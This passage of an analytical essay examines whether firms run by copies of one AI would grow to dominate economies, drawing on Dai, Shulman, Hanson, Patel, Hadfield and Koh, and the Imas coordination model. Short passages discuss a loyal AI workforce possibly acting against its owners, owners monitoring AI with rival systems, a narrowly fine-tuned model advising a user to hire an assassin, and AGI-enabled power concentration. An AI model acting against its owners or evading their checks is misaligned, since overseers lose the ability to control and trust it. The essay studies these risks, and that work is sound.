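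Suppose a bit more effort by a manager adds $60 when she and headquarters run her café and $12 when she runs it alone, so α is 0.2. Suppose it adds $108 when headquarters has both cafés or when all three work together, so λ is 1.8. If she owns her café, she gains half of $12, a sixth of $60 and a third of $108, which comes to $52. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gains nothing from the orders in which she joins before headquarters, but she gets a sixth and a third of $108, which comes to $54. She therefore has slightly more reason to try hard as an employee. If λ were 1.5, she would gain $46 as an owner and $45 as an employee, so she would try harder as an owner.

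The two arrangements give her equal incentives when λ = 1 + 3α, which is 1.6 here. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. So if λ is greater than 1 + 3α, everyone puts in more effort under central ownership, and the business does better because they had all been putting in too little. Central ownership can also do better at a lower λ if headquarters' effort matters enough.

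Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then assume that the ovens are useless without the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, which she cannot pass on. If headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager on its side, it can run only one café, so that part of the bargaining no longer includes a coordination gain. In the example with λ at 1.8, a manager's gain as an employee falls from $54 to $46, while as an owner she still gets $52. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, so local ownership is better whenever a manager could earn anything on her own, however large λ is.

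AI can change this result by making the knowledge transferable. Software can digitize old records, learn experts' habits from transcripts of their work, and find patterns in sales that no shopkeeper would notice. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's head office, with detailed data from its tills, may know more about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream than a local shopkeeper would. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the ovens, central ownership is again better when λ exceeds 1 + 3α. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could also spread from the centre, and a small café with access to a chain's expertise might not need the chain. But they expect the centre to keep its advantage where coordination matters a lot.

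AI could also let headquarters attend to more cafés. With N managers and a headquarters that can handle only K cafés at a time, the condition for central ownership becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, 2.4 if it can handle fifty, and 1.2 if it can handle them all. The threshold is high at low capacity partly because the formula assumes that a café headquarters has no time for loses even the ordinary value of working with headquarters. If such a café lost only the coordination gain, the threshold when headquarters can handle ten would fall from about 12 to about 3.

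The model supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Hayek's planner does not know what to do, but the headquarters in this model coordinates the cafés correctly once it has the knowledge and the time. Local ownership does better only because managers who expect a poor bargain make less effort, so the result again depends on managers having interests of their own. The model gives a reason for firms to grow, but because it has no rival chains, it cannot show how large they would become or whether one would end up without competitors.

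### The evidence so far

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they cite early signs of all three. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers accounted for less than 15% of retail sales in the 1970s and account for more than 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s.

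Other research they cite finds that firms which invest heavily in information technology grow larger and gain market share, mainly by selling more rather than hiring more people. This fits the theory, but large firms may also buy more technology because they are large. Tax records going back to the 1930s show that concentration in American business was rising long before computers, so information technology cannot be the whole cause. Private equity firms have also been buying up small businesses, from optometrists to car washes, and these mergers can raise concentration without any change in who knows what.

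Concentration figures also measure who owns the shops, not who makes the decisions, so a chain could grow while giving its managers more freedom. Mrs. Fields and Walmart are better evidence about decisions, but they are only two companies, both in a business where head office can count nearly everything that matters. Hardly any of the evidence involves AI of the kind the theory is about. The closest case is an experiment in which Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, which did not make a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves say that past trends do not necessarily predict what more powerful AI will do.

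### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions may stay local. People still read faces and handle rare cases better than machines in some settings, although this advantage should shrink if AI keeps improving. Signals take time to travel, so a trading program sits next to the exchange and a rover on Mars has to steer itself. Contracts between machines will leave gaps, because nobody can foresee every situation. Governments can block mergers or restrict the pooling of data, and people may simply prefer a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy, though the decline may not be steady, since local decisions have an advantage in turbulent times.

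Most of these reasons favour making decisions locally, but they don't imply that the decision-makers must be independent. A Mars rover chooses its own path around a rock, but it has no aims that compete with those of its operators. Unforeseen situations are a stronger reason for separate ownership, but only if the systems have different interests to protect. Antitrust law keeps owners separate as long as governments can enforce it.

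Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018) gives a different reason to expect planning to fail, which is that more computing power makes the economy more complicated as well as making the planner more capable. A modern computer could perhaps run a small economy like one from 1800. But today's firms and individuals use AIs to make their own decisions, and a planner would have to predict all those decisions, so it never catches up.

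This is a good argument against a planner whose rivals have AIs about as capable as its own, but it assumes that other people will go on owning such AIs, which is the point in dispute. If one actor controlled nearly all the computing power, most of the AIs in the economy would carry out its decisions, and it would not need to predict them the way it would predict other people's AIs. The argument is also only that an AI could never organize an economy perfectly. A firm can plan badly and still outgrow its competitors, as long as they do worse.

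### Central control and experiment

Central control may harm innovation more than it harms daily efficiency. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that central control works well when an economy is refining known methods and badly when nobody knows which methods will work. Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japanese research spending went on improving production processes. Japan's closely linked business groups suited this kind of progress, but the country stalled when the most important innovations shifted to software. The Soviet Union put a man in space but then fell behind in computing, where its centrally run electronics city, Zelenograd, could not match the competing firms of Silicon Valley.

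Frey credits American antitrust policy with keeping markets open to new firms. The government pressed IBM to sell its software separately from its computers and broke up AT&T, which made room for the firms that built the internet economy. He thinks both leading AI powers are now moving in the wrong direction. In China, licences, credit and contracts increasingly go to politically reliable conglomerates, and officials chase targets such as patent counts, which produces many low-value patents. In the United States, contracts that stop workers from joining competitors slow the spread of know-how, and established firms lobby for rules that protect them.

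Comparisons between whole countries cannot isolate the effect of central control, since Japan also had a banking crisis and the Soviet Union was also a dictatorship. Still, the pattern fits Hayek's account well, because a planner who does not know which idea will work has to let people try ideas the planner thinks are bad. A large organization can do some of this by funding competing teams, but someone at the top can still cancel them all, whereas an inventor in a market who is turned down by one investor can go to another.

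In Frey's cases, centralized economies fell behind more open ones. The Soviet Union's weakness in computing mattered so much because the United States could overtake it. A country or company that centralized too early might lose its lead in the same way, which would make dominance harder to achieve. But an actor with no rivals left could innovate slowly for a very long time without being overtaken.

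## What changes when the workers are copies of one AI

Most theories of why firms stop growing assume that the people inside them want different things. Employees slack off, division managers guard their budgets, and a toolmaker who has sold his workshop stops improving his tools. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai considered how large firms would become if these differences disappeared. Dai imagined a company staffed entirely by artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs that can do roughly any mental work a person can do. All of them try to do what the chief executive wants.

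Large firms would have big advantages if they were no harder to manage than small ones. They can spread fixed costs, such as research, over more sales, and some products become more useful as more people use them. A merger can also stop two monopolies from each adding a markup to the same product. Suppose one company is the only maker of a chip that costs $20 to produce, and another is the only maker of a phone that needs the chip and no other inputs. At a price of P dollars, (100 − P) thousand people buy the phone. The chip maker earns most by charging $60, and the phone maker then earns most by charging $80. At that price, 20,000 people buy the phone, and the two companies together earn $1.2 million. If they merge, the chip costs them only $20, and they earn most by charging $60 for the phone. They then sell 40,000 phones and earn $1.6 million, and buyers also do better.

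Human firms cannot keep merging like this because, in Dai's view, coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. The company of AGIs would avoid almost all the coordination costs that come from differing values. It would not need auditors to check on the staff or bonuses to motivate them. The workers would not have to prove their worth to one another, as job applicants may do by getting degrees they will never use.

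They would also have no reason to hide information from each other. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and one buyer would pay up to $30 for it and another up to $16. A seller who knew this would charge each buyer slightly less than his limit, and both would buy. But neither buyer has any reason to tell her his limit, so she sets a single price. She charges $30, because she earns $20 by selling to one buyer at that price and only $12 by selling to both at $16. The second buyer goes without a product that he values at $6 more than it costs to make. Copies with the same aim could ask each other what they need to know.

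Judging by output alone, Dai saw no reason not to have copies of one AGI control everything. The AI would not need ambitions of its own, as long as every copy served the same person. Bostrom had made many of the same points in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He added that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

### Copied minds and copied managers

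Nine years before Dai's post, Carl Shulman described how copies might come to act as a single unit. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he considered emulations, programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He used "superorganism" for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In an Oxford talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he made the same argument about intelligent software in general and compared the result to social insects.

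People do their best work when they are rested and interested, which is only part of the day. An operator could save an emulation in that state, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist deletion, but members of a superorganism would accept it. He expected larger gains from experimenting with teaching methods. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

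The same procedure would keep the copies loyal. An operator could test a saved emulation in staged situations, start as many copies as needed, and delete each one before experience changed its values. Shulman also expected competition to favour superorganisms. If emulations are cheap to copy, people will keep copying them until wages barely cover the cost of their hardware, and then even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware.

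Copies do not automatically care about one another. Two copies of a selfish person have the same character but opposed interests, because each wants money for itself. Shulman argued that even a selfish emulation would have a reason to change this before being copied. If it expects to become two copies and cares equally about both, it does best if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself. Dai's argument also requires copies to care about the same outcome, not just to have the same personality.

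*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) applies similar ideas to an ordinary company, though Patel was only 25% sure that he had roughly described how firms of AGIs would work. Google's chief executive cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every software change and answer every customer. Google could also copy a team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. A central AI would send out specialized copies and take in what they learned.

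Patel borrows a question from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies have not cloned themselves and taken over every market. Gwern answered that companies are made of people, whom nobody can copy. Companies made of software could reproduce, and competition could then improve them through selection, much as it does species.

### Limits that shrink or disappear

According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), the obstacles that stop firms from growing without limit seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. This holds more for some obstacles than for others.

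This is most clearly true of Holmstrom's problem of effort in teams, which arises because each member receives only part of what he adds. If each copy instead cares about the whole team's output minus the cost of everyone's effort, it takes into account everything it adds and works at the efficient level, whatever the team's size. Nobody has to observe anyone's effort, and the team does not need an outside owner to punish it when output falls short. The drawbacks of mergers would disappear too, because the managers of the merged businesses would no longer have interests of their own.

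Copies would not ask for extra pay to join a large firm, as Coase thought some people would. But a firm that bought much of the world's supply of chips would still push up their price. An AI firm could reduce the mistakes that Coase expected growing firms to make by using more computing power for its decisions. Patel suggests that Google might spend $100 billion a year on its AI chief executive, which could simulate a thousand strategies before choosing one. But it cannot reliably learn from simulation what nobody has found out yet, such as whether customers will buy a new product.

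Copies with shared aims would still face Williamson's loss of control between layers. AI could reduce that loss by passing on messages more accurately and by letting each manager oversee more workers, so that the firm needs fewer layers. If each manager has ten subordinates, a million workers are six steps below the top. If each step preserves 90% of the boss's intentions, the workers carry out 53% of them. With a thousand subordinates per manager, the workers are two steps below the top and carry out 81%.

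Patel goes further and expects almost no miscommunication, because copies could exchange the numerical patterns inside their networks directly instead of using words. This seems too optimistic for a very large firm, since some AI still has to process what the copies send. If a million copies each wrote a thousand words an hour, a central AI that read everything would have to read a billion words an hour. If every copy read everything, the total would be a quadrillion, and doubling the number of copies would quadruple it. The firm would have to rely on summaries, which leave things out. Patel suggests in a note that a firm may want its AIs to keep their messages short anyway, because compressing information helps turn it into insight.

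Copying spreads skills better than it spreads current facts. A copy of a skilled baker would have even the skills she cannot put into words. A developer can also train the lessons from one copy's work into the model and update all the other copies. This weakens Hayek's argument against central planning where the planner lacks tacit knowledge, but much less where the planner doesn't know what changed that morning.

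Distance would also matter less. A signal can reach any point on Earth in a fraction of a second, so delays would rarely prevent a head office from directing its copies. But moving goods and machines would take as long as it does now.

Soon after Dai's post appeared, Rohin Shah raised the problem of communication. In his experience of large companies, disagreeing with the company's aims was less of a problem than understanding its plan, which was too large and complex. Loyal AIs might find the whole plan just as hard to learn. Dai answered that they would not have to learn it, because each division could run like a separate company, with a chief executive who steps in only on the rare occasions when coordination would be useful. Williamson thought human firms could not manage this kind of selective intervention, but it could work if the divisions had no interests of their own to protect.

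Shah replied that divisions of one firm no longer compete with outside firms, so head office learns less about which of them are doing badly. Dai said each division could keep its own accounts, and head office could close any that lost money. But Shah had assumed that each division would become a monopoly in its field, which would leave nothing to compare it with. Rothbard had the same worry about a firm with no outside prices. Patel shares it, and thinks even an AI firm would need profits and losses in a real market to correct its planning, so he doesn't regard a single firm for the whole economy as inevitable. Dai's argument is therefore a stronger case for much larger firms than for a single firm.

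### Errors and owners

Copying an AI also copies its mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of fault 10% of the time. Three reviewers who make errors independently will all miss it only once in a thousand cases. Three copies of one AI may all miss it for the same reason, and then the second and third reviews add almost nothing. Copies that see different evidence will make somewhat different mistakes, but a trick that fools one copy will probably fool many others. Hadfield and Koh point out that mistakes shared by copies, both within and between firms, would not cancel out across the economy. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

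A human organization usually contains someone who thinks the plan is foolish. Such disagreement accounts for much of what Dai counts as coordination costs, but it sometimes saves the organization. An AI firm could use several different AIs to get independent opinions, but it would then lose some of the advantages of using copies.

The owner's agency problem also remains, and may get worse. As Hadfield and Koh stress, today's developers cannot be sure what aims their systems have learned, because the rewards and examples used in training never cover every situation. Patel notes that the AIs running his automated firm would know everything about it, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. A fully united workforce might therefore act together against its owner.

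This matters more for who holds power than for how many actors there are, since a firm whose copies share an aim is one actor whoever chose the aim. But owners who do not trust their AI might limit its authority, hire people to watch it, or use a rival developer's AI to check its work. These measures bring back the monitoring costs that Dai expected to disappear, so his argument holds only if owners can verify that the copies are loyal or do not care enough to check.

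### Whether copies would keep the same aim

Hanson thinks Shulman was too optimistic about shared values. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that the parts of a large system adapt to their own circumstances and that their values may change as a result. A mind's values may not sit in a small separate file that engineers can hold fixed while the rest changes, and detecting differences could take a lot of resources. He added that both species and organizations enforce loyalty much more on small scales than on large ones. For example, the parts of one brain agree better than the members of a family, and the members of a firm agree better than the citizens of a nation. He concluded that groups with shared values might become somewhat larger than they are now, but saw no reason to expect one that included everybody.

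Hanson's examples mostly involve parts that differ from the start. The roughly 30 trillion cells in a human body have almost the same genes, and they cooperate extremely well. But some cells mutate and become cancers, so the body has to guard against them constantly. This suggests that copies can cooperate on an enormous scale, but that keeping them cooperating takes continual work.

Shulman proposed replacing each copy with a fresh one before it could drift. That works for short jobs, but it throws away whatever the copy has learned unless the operator first saves a new version and tests it again. Hanson also objected that nobody may be able to merge copies with different jobs into one mind that keeps all their skills. A single version that does every task fairly well may be much worse at each than the best specialist.

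Dai accepts that emulations face this trade-off, because the people who are best at different jobs have different values. He thinks the parts of an AGI could probably specialize and still share the aims of the whole. He offers no evidence for this, and the evidence from current systems is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write software with security flaws. After this training, the model advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin, which the original model had not done. This shows that narrow training can change behaviour far outside the task. But the researchers had trained the model to do something harmful, and training another copy to lay bricks might not change its aims.

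*AGIs as collectives* predicts strong incentives to copy a single AGI many times, but it similarly suggests that the copies may end up with different goals. Retraining the group would be difficult because it is hard to tell which copy deserves credit for a result. For example, a copy that starts to learn a new skill may get in the others' way at first, and the resulting drop in the group's reward teaches it to stop trying.

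Hanson also objects that shared values may do little for coordination. In his view, coordination can be quite poor even with perfect agreement, and people already get most of the benefits Shulman describes from property rights, contracts and trade. Dai took this seriously enough to remain uncertain, but said he could not find where Hanson had listed the other factors that affect coordination, and that Hanson did not answer when he asked. Limited attention and lost messages are obvious candidates.

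The copies do not need to agree perfectly for firms to grow. Walmart reached its current size despite the usual conflicts of interest among its employees, so AIs with much smaller conflicts could probably run a much larger firm. It is harder to say whether they could run the whole economy, because small differences might build up over many copies and many years. A developer could also update all the copies at once, which might change the organization's aims without making the copies disagree.

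### Cheaper markets

AI could also make firms smaller, because it can do the work of using markets. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them, all very cheaply. They expect this to change what firms make themselves and what they buy. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) makes much the same argument and extends it to making payments and checking results.

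Shahidi and colleagues think markets may still have friction. Agents that make it easy to apply for jobs may overwhelm employers with applications, and sellers may find new ways to disguise their prices. The market for agents may also become as concentrated as the market for the underlying models. Their analysis excludes AI that surpasses humans in every respect, so it concerns a milder change than Dai's.

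Klein and Wieczorek (2026) make a fuller case for smaller firms in *The Headless Firm*. If 1,000 suppliers of AI services each need a separate connection to every other, there are 499,500 connections to build and maintain. With a common protocol, each supplier connects once, so 1,000 are enough. Firms could then buy most of what they need from specialists, and the remaining cost would mostly be checking the results.

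Their model gives the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers as

b·k^γ + d·q·k²

The first term is the cost of checking with reusable tests, which grows more slowly than the number of suppliers when γ is below 1. The second term is the cost of making sure that different suppliers' work fits together. The fraction of suppliers whose results must agree is q, and b and d set the cost of each kind of check. If γ is 0.5 and the number of suppliers rises from 5 to 20, the first term doubles and the second grows sixteenfold. Buying from many specialists therefore works for research or customer support, where people can check most pieces separately, but works badly for a bank's central ledger, where every entry has to agree with the others.

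Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI also makes large firms easier to manage. They expect AI to favour large firms where knowledge changes slowly, as in logistics and manufacturing, and small ones where it changes quickly, as in medicine, law and software. A legal specialist can spread the cost of keeping up with new rules over hundreds of clients, while a firm that does its own legal work bears it alone. They also say that politics and career worries protect weak teams inside a firm, while a customer can replace a weak supplier at once.

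These reasons are less persuasive when the workers are copies. A large firm could also sell its legal service to outside clients, spreading the cost just as widely. Copies without careers would have no reason to protect a weak team. Klein and Wieczorek disclose a conflict of interest, since they run a company that builds software for the kind of business they describe. They also acknowledge that they assume γ is below 1 and that nobody has tested their prediction against long-run data on firm sizes. Even if they are right, power might be more concentrated than the number of firms suggests. They expect a few very large companies to coordinate the specialists, and warn that such a company could become a gatekeeper if it controlled identity, reputation or prices.

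AI can write a contract in seconds, but the buyer and seller each still want a better price and have reasons to hide what they know. Someone also has to answer for the result, and *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that a comparison of market costs leaves out who that is when different firms do the work, organize it and use it. A firm of copies with a single aim would avoid these conflicts of interest, and responsibility would be easier to settle because one owner would answer for everything. If the copies did share an aim, AI would probably cut the costs of running a firm more than the costs of using markets, but otherwise either could fall more.

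Hadfield and Koh identify several factors that would influence which effect is stronger, but they do not forecast the outcome. One is whether AIs keep getting cheaper or better at a job as they do more of it. Their work produces data that can improve every copy in the firm, and if the improvement continues, the largest producer keeps its advantage. Another is whether skill in one industry carries over to others. In a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, firms can merge to combine their abilities or split to divide them. As it becomes cheaper to keep different abilities in one firm and different markets come to need similar abilities, the economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. AI might also create new industries, and it is unclear whether new or existing firms would lead them.

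The sudden switch matters for forecasting because the cost of running a large firm could fall for years with little visible effect on firm sizes, and the economy could then become concentrated quickly. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms may still face competition, so concentration alone would not show that any of them had market power.

### When rivals have equally good AI

Dai expected states to go further than companies. He thought some governments would nationalize their whole economies as soon as it became feasible and put them under one AGI, perhaps one that obeyed a supreme leader or a small group. They would then outcompete countries that refused, unless those countries had some other advantage. Shulman had similarly argued that if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms might soon have most of the world's economic and military power, and others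 might drop their restrictions to keep up.

Shah was sceptical about how this would happen. He thought that existing institutions would probably keep preventing companies from becoming too powerful, so the danger lay with governments that their people could no longer control. He also asked what countries compete on in peacetime, since a country with a less efficient economy does not disappear. Without something like natural selection, Dai's prediction would come true only if governments thought the argument through and trusted it enough to act.

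Dai replied that some countries have authoritarian governments that would tend to centralize anyway, and that others have weak laws against economic concentration. Rivalry for military power and prestige would add to the pressure to centralize. He noted that many people in the West supported central planning when it seemed the Soviet economy might overtake theirs, though he admitted that this was also a warning about predicting the future from theory. He agreed that fear of concentrated power would persist in some countries, but argued that these countries would lose influence if they fell far behind.

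The exchange leaves open whether any one country would win. Rose Hadshar raised this problem in the comments on *New 80k problem profile*, which discussed *Extreme power concentration* (2025), her 80,000 Hours profile of AI-enabled power concentration. A reader had said that Dai's argument was the most important one about economic dominance and that the profile had left it out. Hadshar doubted that economies of scale would continue without limit, since a single system might be less creative and more exposed to shared failures. She also argued that scale would lead to extreme concentration only if there were also a large gap in AI capability. If many countries had similarly good AI, they could all work out that it was best to run everything with one system, and she saw no reason why one of them would then dominate.

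This is a strong objection to the idea that Dai's argument leads to a single world power. If every major country reorganized this way, several huge blocs would probably replace the hundreds of millions of separate firms, and the world would still be multipolar.

But a larger country could still have an advantage over a smaller one with the same AI. Suppose that doubling the resources of an economy run by one AI multiplied its output by 2.2. A country with twice its rival's resources would then get 10% more output from each unit of resources. Smaller countries could close the gap by combining their economies under one AI system, but they would first have to agree on whose instructions it would follow.

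## How well AI agents work together: a model and the measurements

Dai's case for giant AI firms assumes that output per copy would not fall as the number of copies of one AI grew. In October 2026 Imas and colleagues built a model that shows how much depends on this assumption. Each worker in the model, human or AI, has two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at the work itself, such as coding or writing. Coordination is whatever helps workers produce more together, including clear communication, shared norms and common aims.

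In a firm with m workers, output per worker is

L · e^(φm/(1+m)) · (1+m)^(c−1)

L is the firm's competence, which raises output by the same proportion at every size. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, and φ sets how large this gain can get. It grows quickly at first and then levels off, since a team of twelve can specialize much more than a team of two, but going from 600 workers to 1,200 adds almost nothing. The last term depends on c, the workers' average coordination. If c is less than 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows, because each worker has to spread the same attention over more colleagues.

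The best firm size is the size at which output per worker is highest. At that point, a little more growth would raise the middle term by the same percentage as it lowers the last one, which gives

m* = φ/(1 − c) − 1

Imas and colleagues set φ at 7/4. The best size is then 6 workers if c is 0.75, 16.5 if c is 0.9, and 174 if c is 0.99. (The model allows fractions of a worker.) L does not appear in this formula, so if all of a firm's workers become more skilled, it produces more but its best size stays the same.

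Their main example uses coders with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, in a business that needs both. A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which is close to the weaker skill, so a firm of coders has an L of 1.8. With c at 0.75, a coder produces 3.6 units alone and 5.0 in a firm of six. Twelve coders produce 57.2 units in a single firm and 59.5 in two firms of six, so competition leads to two firms. Compared with a firm of six, the firm of twelve gains 12% in output per coder from dividing the work more finely but loses 14% from having more colleagues. If c were 0.9, the single firm would produce 84 units and the two smaller ones 80 in total, so all twelve would work in one firm.

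Replacing half of the coders with writers, who have the opposite skills, raises L from 1.8 to 5 and nearly triples output, but the best firm still has six people. A coordinator has a skill of only 1 at coding and at writing, but her coordination is 0.97. Adding her to a team of three coders and three writers raises its output from 83 units to 91 and its best size from six to seven.

As c approaches 1, the best size increases enormously, but being the wrong size matters less. With c at 0.99, a firm of 1,740 workers is ten times the best size, yet each worker produces only 1.4% less than in a firm of 174. If c is exactly 1, output per worker keeps rising with size towards a ceiling. Above 1 it rises without limit, though the gain can still be slight. With c at 1.05, a large firm that grows tenfold gets about 12% more from each worker. The economy imagined earlier, whose output multiplies by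 2.2 when its resources double, would have a c of about 1.14.

### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues use the model to compare four kinds of AI. Minimal AGI at least matches the average person working alone in both competence and coordination, but it does not beat the best person at every task, and its c is below 1. Supercompetent AI beats everyone at every task, but its c is not above 1. Supercooperative AI has a c above 1 but does not beat everyone at every task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) beats everyone at every task and has a c above 1.

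They put each kind into a small economy with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Firms can run as many copies of the AI as they like for 1 each, and people will not work for less than 0.25. Everyone sells into two markets. In the large market, buyers will pay 0.3 per unit for any amount that this economy's people could make. In the niche market, the price falls as output rises and reaches zero at 200 units.

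| Kind of AI | Task skill | c | Best size of an all-AI firm | Large market | Niche market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | 1.7 | 0.78 | 7 | many small firms | small AI firms |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | many small firms | human firms and a little AI production |
| Supercooperative | 1.7 | 1.60 | no limit | one giant AI firm | human firms and mixed firms |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | no limit | one giant AI firm | human firms and a little AI production |

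In this economy, the number of firms in the large market depends on coordination and hardly at all on competence. An AI better than every human at every task would still work in firms of about seven if its copies coordinated no better than people do, while copies of an AI with very modest skills would form one giant firm if their c were above 1. People who expect a single firm because AI will become extremely capable are therefore also assuming that capable AIs will work well together.

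### Why the giant firm needs a large market

When c is above 1, each unit of output gets cheaper as a firm grows, but only if the firm can sell the extra output. Imas and colleagues prove that as the market grows without limit, each firm's share shrinks towards zero if the AI's c is below 1, and almost all output goes to firms about as large as the whole market if c is above 1. In a limited market, a firm may run out of customers before its size gives it much of an advantage.

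A single firm's advantage over two may be small even in a large market. A firm that uses m copies makes roughly m^c units, so two equal firms need 2^(1 − 1/c) times as many copies in total to match the output of one. That is 30% more if c is 1.6, but only 3.4% more if c is 1.05. Only cost matters in the model, so one firm wins in either case. Real customers might well pay 3% extra to avoid depending on a single supplier, and a government that wanted to keep two suppliers could do so cheaply.

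Human firms survive in the niche market because people there cost less than AIs. Even the ASI, with a skill of 12, needs almost four copies to supply the whole niche, at a cost of nearly 0.020 per unit. The twelve coders and writers can make 165 units, and since each would work for as little as 0.25, their output can cost as little as 0.018 per unit. This is a case of comparative advantage, because the AI is better at both tasks but employing people is still cheaper. However, their pay has fallen from 4.15 before AI to 0.27, so they have lost almost all the benefit.

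Their survival also depends on the assumption that a person will work for a quarter of what it costs to run a copy. If people could earn 1 elsewhere, their output would cost 0.073 per unit and the ASI would take the niche as well. Imas and colleagues use this higher figure in another example, where the AI has a skill of 4 and its c slowly rises. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until c reaches about 0.85, when AI firms become slightly cheaper and every human firm closes. So AI firms can replace all the human firms while c is still well below 1, but the AI firms remain small and numerous.

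### What the model assumes

Imas and colleagues say repeatedly that their scenarios are not forecasts, and they call the formula for output per worker "a little 'ad hoc'". They expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limits on capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a real economy from collapsing into one firm.

The model leaves out two of these obstacles because of how it treats AI. It assumes that anyone can rent the same AI at the same price, so no developer can keep its best system for its own use. It also assumes that the price stays the same however many copies a firm runs, even if the firm needs most of the world's chips. The first assumption makes one dominant firm less likely and the second makes it more likely, and it is unclear which matters more.

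The giant firm also has very little power. It earns no profit, because an outsider can propose to reorganize the whole industry at any time and will succeed if the plan leaves nobody worse off. A real firm that made most of an industry's output could use its profits to buy challengers or lobby against them. The model also has no governments or armies, so at most it shows how one firm might come to control more than all its rivals combined. It doesn't show whether anyone could defeat all their rivals.

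The numbers are only illustrations. With φ at 7/4, Walmart's workforce would be the best size for a firm only if c were about 0.9999992, but the average person in the example has a c of 0.78. Walmart may be much larger than its best size, φ may be much higher in retail, or c may change as a firm grows. The formula doesn't allow for the last possibility, because it uses the same c for a team of six and a firm of a million. It also leaves out internal structure, such as Walmart's thousands of shops, whose staff rarely need to talk to staff in other shops.

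The model is simple because it combines lost messages, limited attention and conflicting aims in one number, c, but for the same reason it can't show whether copies of one AI would coordinate well. Removing every conflict of interest might raise c from 0.78 to 0.8 or to 1.2, and we would need measurements to find out which.

### Measurements of AI teams

Researchers have begun to measure how well teams of AI agents work. An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code. A team is usually several copies of one model with different instructions.

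In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of AI agents working in teams built with seven popular software frameworks. The teams failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure and grouped them into faults in system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. Redesigning a system could improve how well it performed.

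Imas and colleagues cite these failure rates as evidence of poor coordination, but that seems too strong. Some of the 14 failures, such as repeating a step or losing track of an earlier conversation, can also happen to an agent working alone. A failure rate is also weak evidence about teamwork unless we know how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks. Cemri and colleagues also observe that teams often do hardly better than single agents on popular tests, which is more useful for judging c. Most of the agents they studied ran on models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now very old.

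*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compares teams of AI agents with single agents given the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Kim and colleagues tested 180 combinations of model, team structure and task, and later increased the number to 260. Some teams had a leader, some had agents that talked to one another as equals, some combined a leader with direct conversation between agents, and some had agents that worked without talking.

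The results depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, where one agent can study a company's sales while another studies its costs, a team with a leader did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Dividing such a task saves very little time, and the agents must use part of their budget to explain to each other what they have done.

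Kim and colleagues found that agents working without talking to each other amplified errors by up to 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a leader. They also found that adding agents tended to bring little or no gain once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. If that held generally, better models would benefit less from teamwork, but the teams had a fixed budget, and the pattern may not hold for teams that can spend more.

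The fixed budget also makes it hard to translate these results into a value of c. Every copy in the model brings its own computing power, so c measures how much output rises when a firm adds both copies and computing power. Kim and colleagues instead compared giving a fixed amount of computing power to one agent with splitting it among several. If a team of four only matched a single agent with the same total budget, their experiment would show no benefit from using a team, but a firm might still gain a lot by giving each of the four a full budget.

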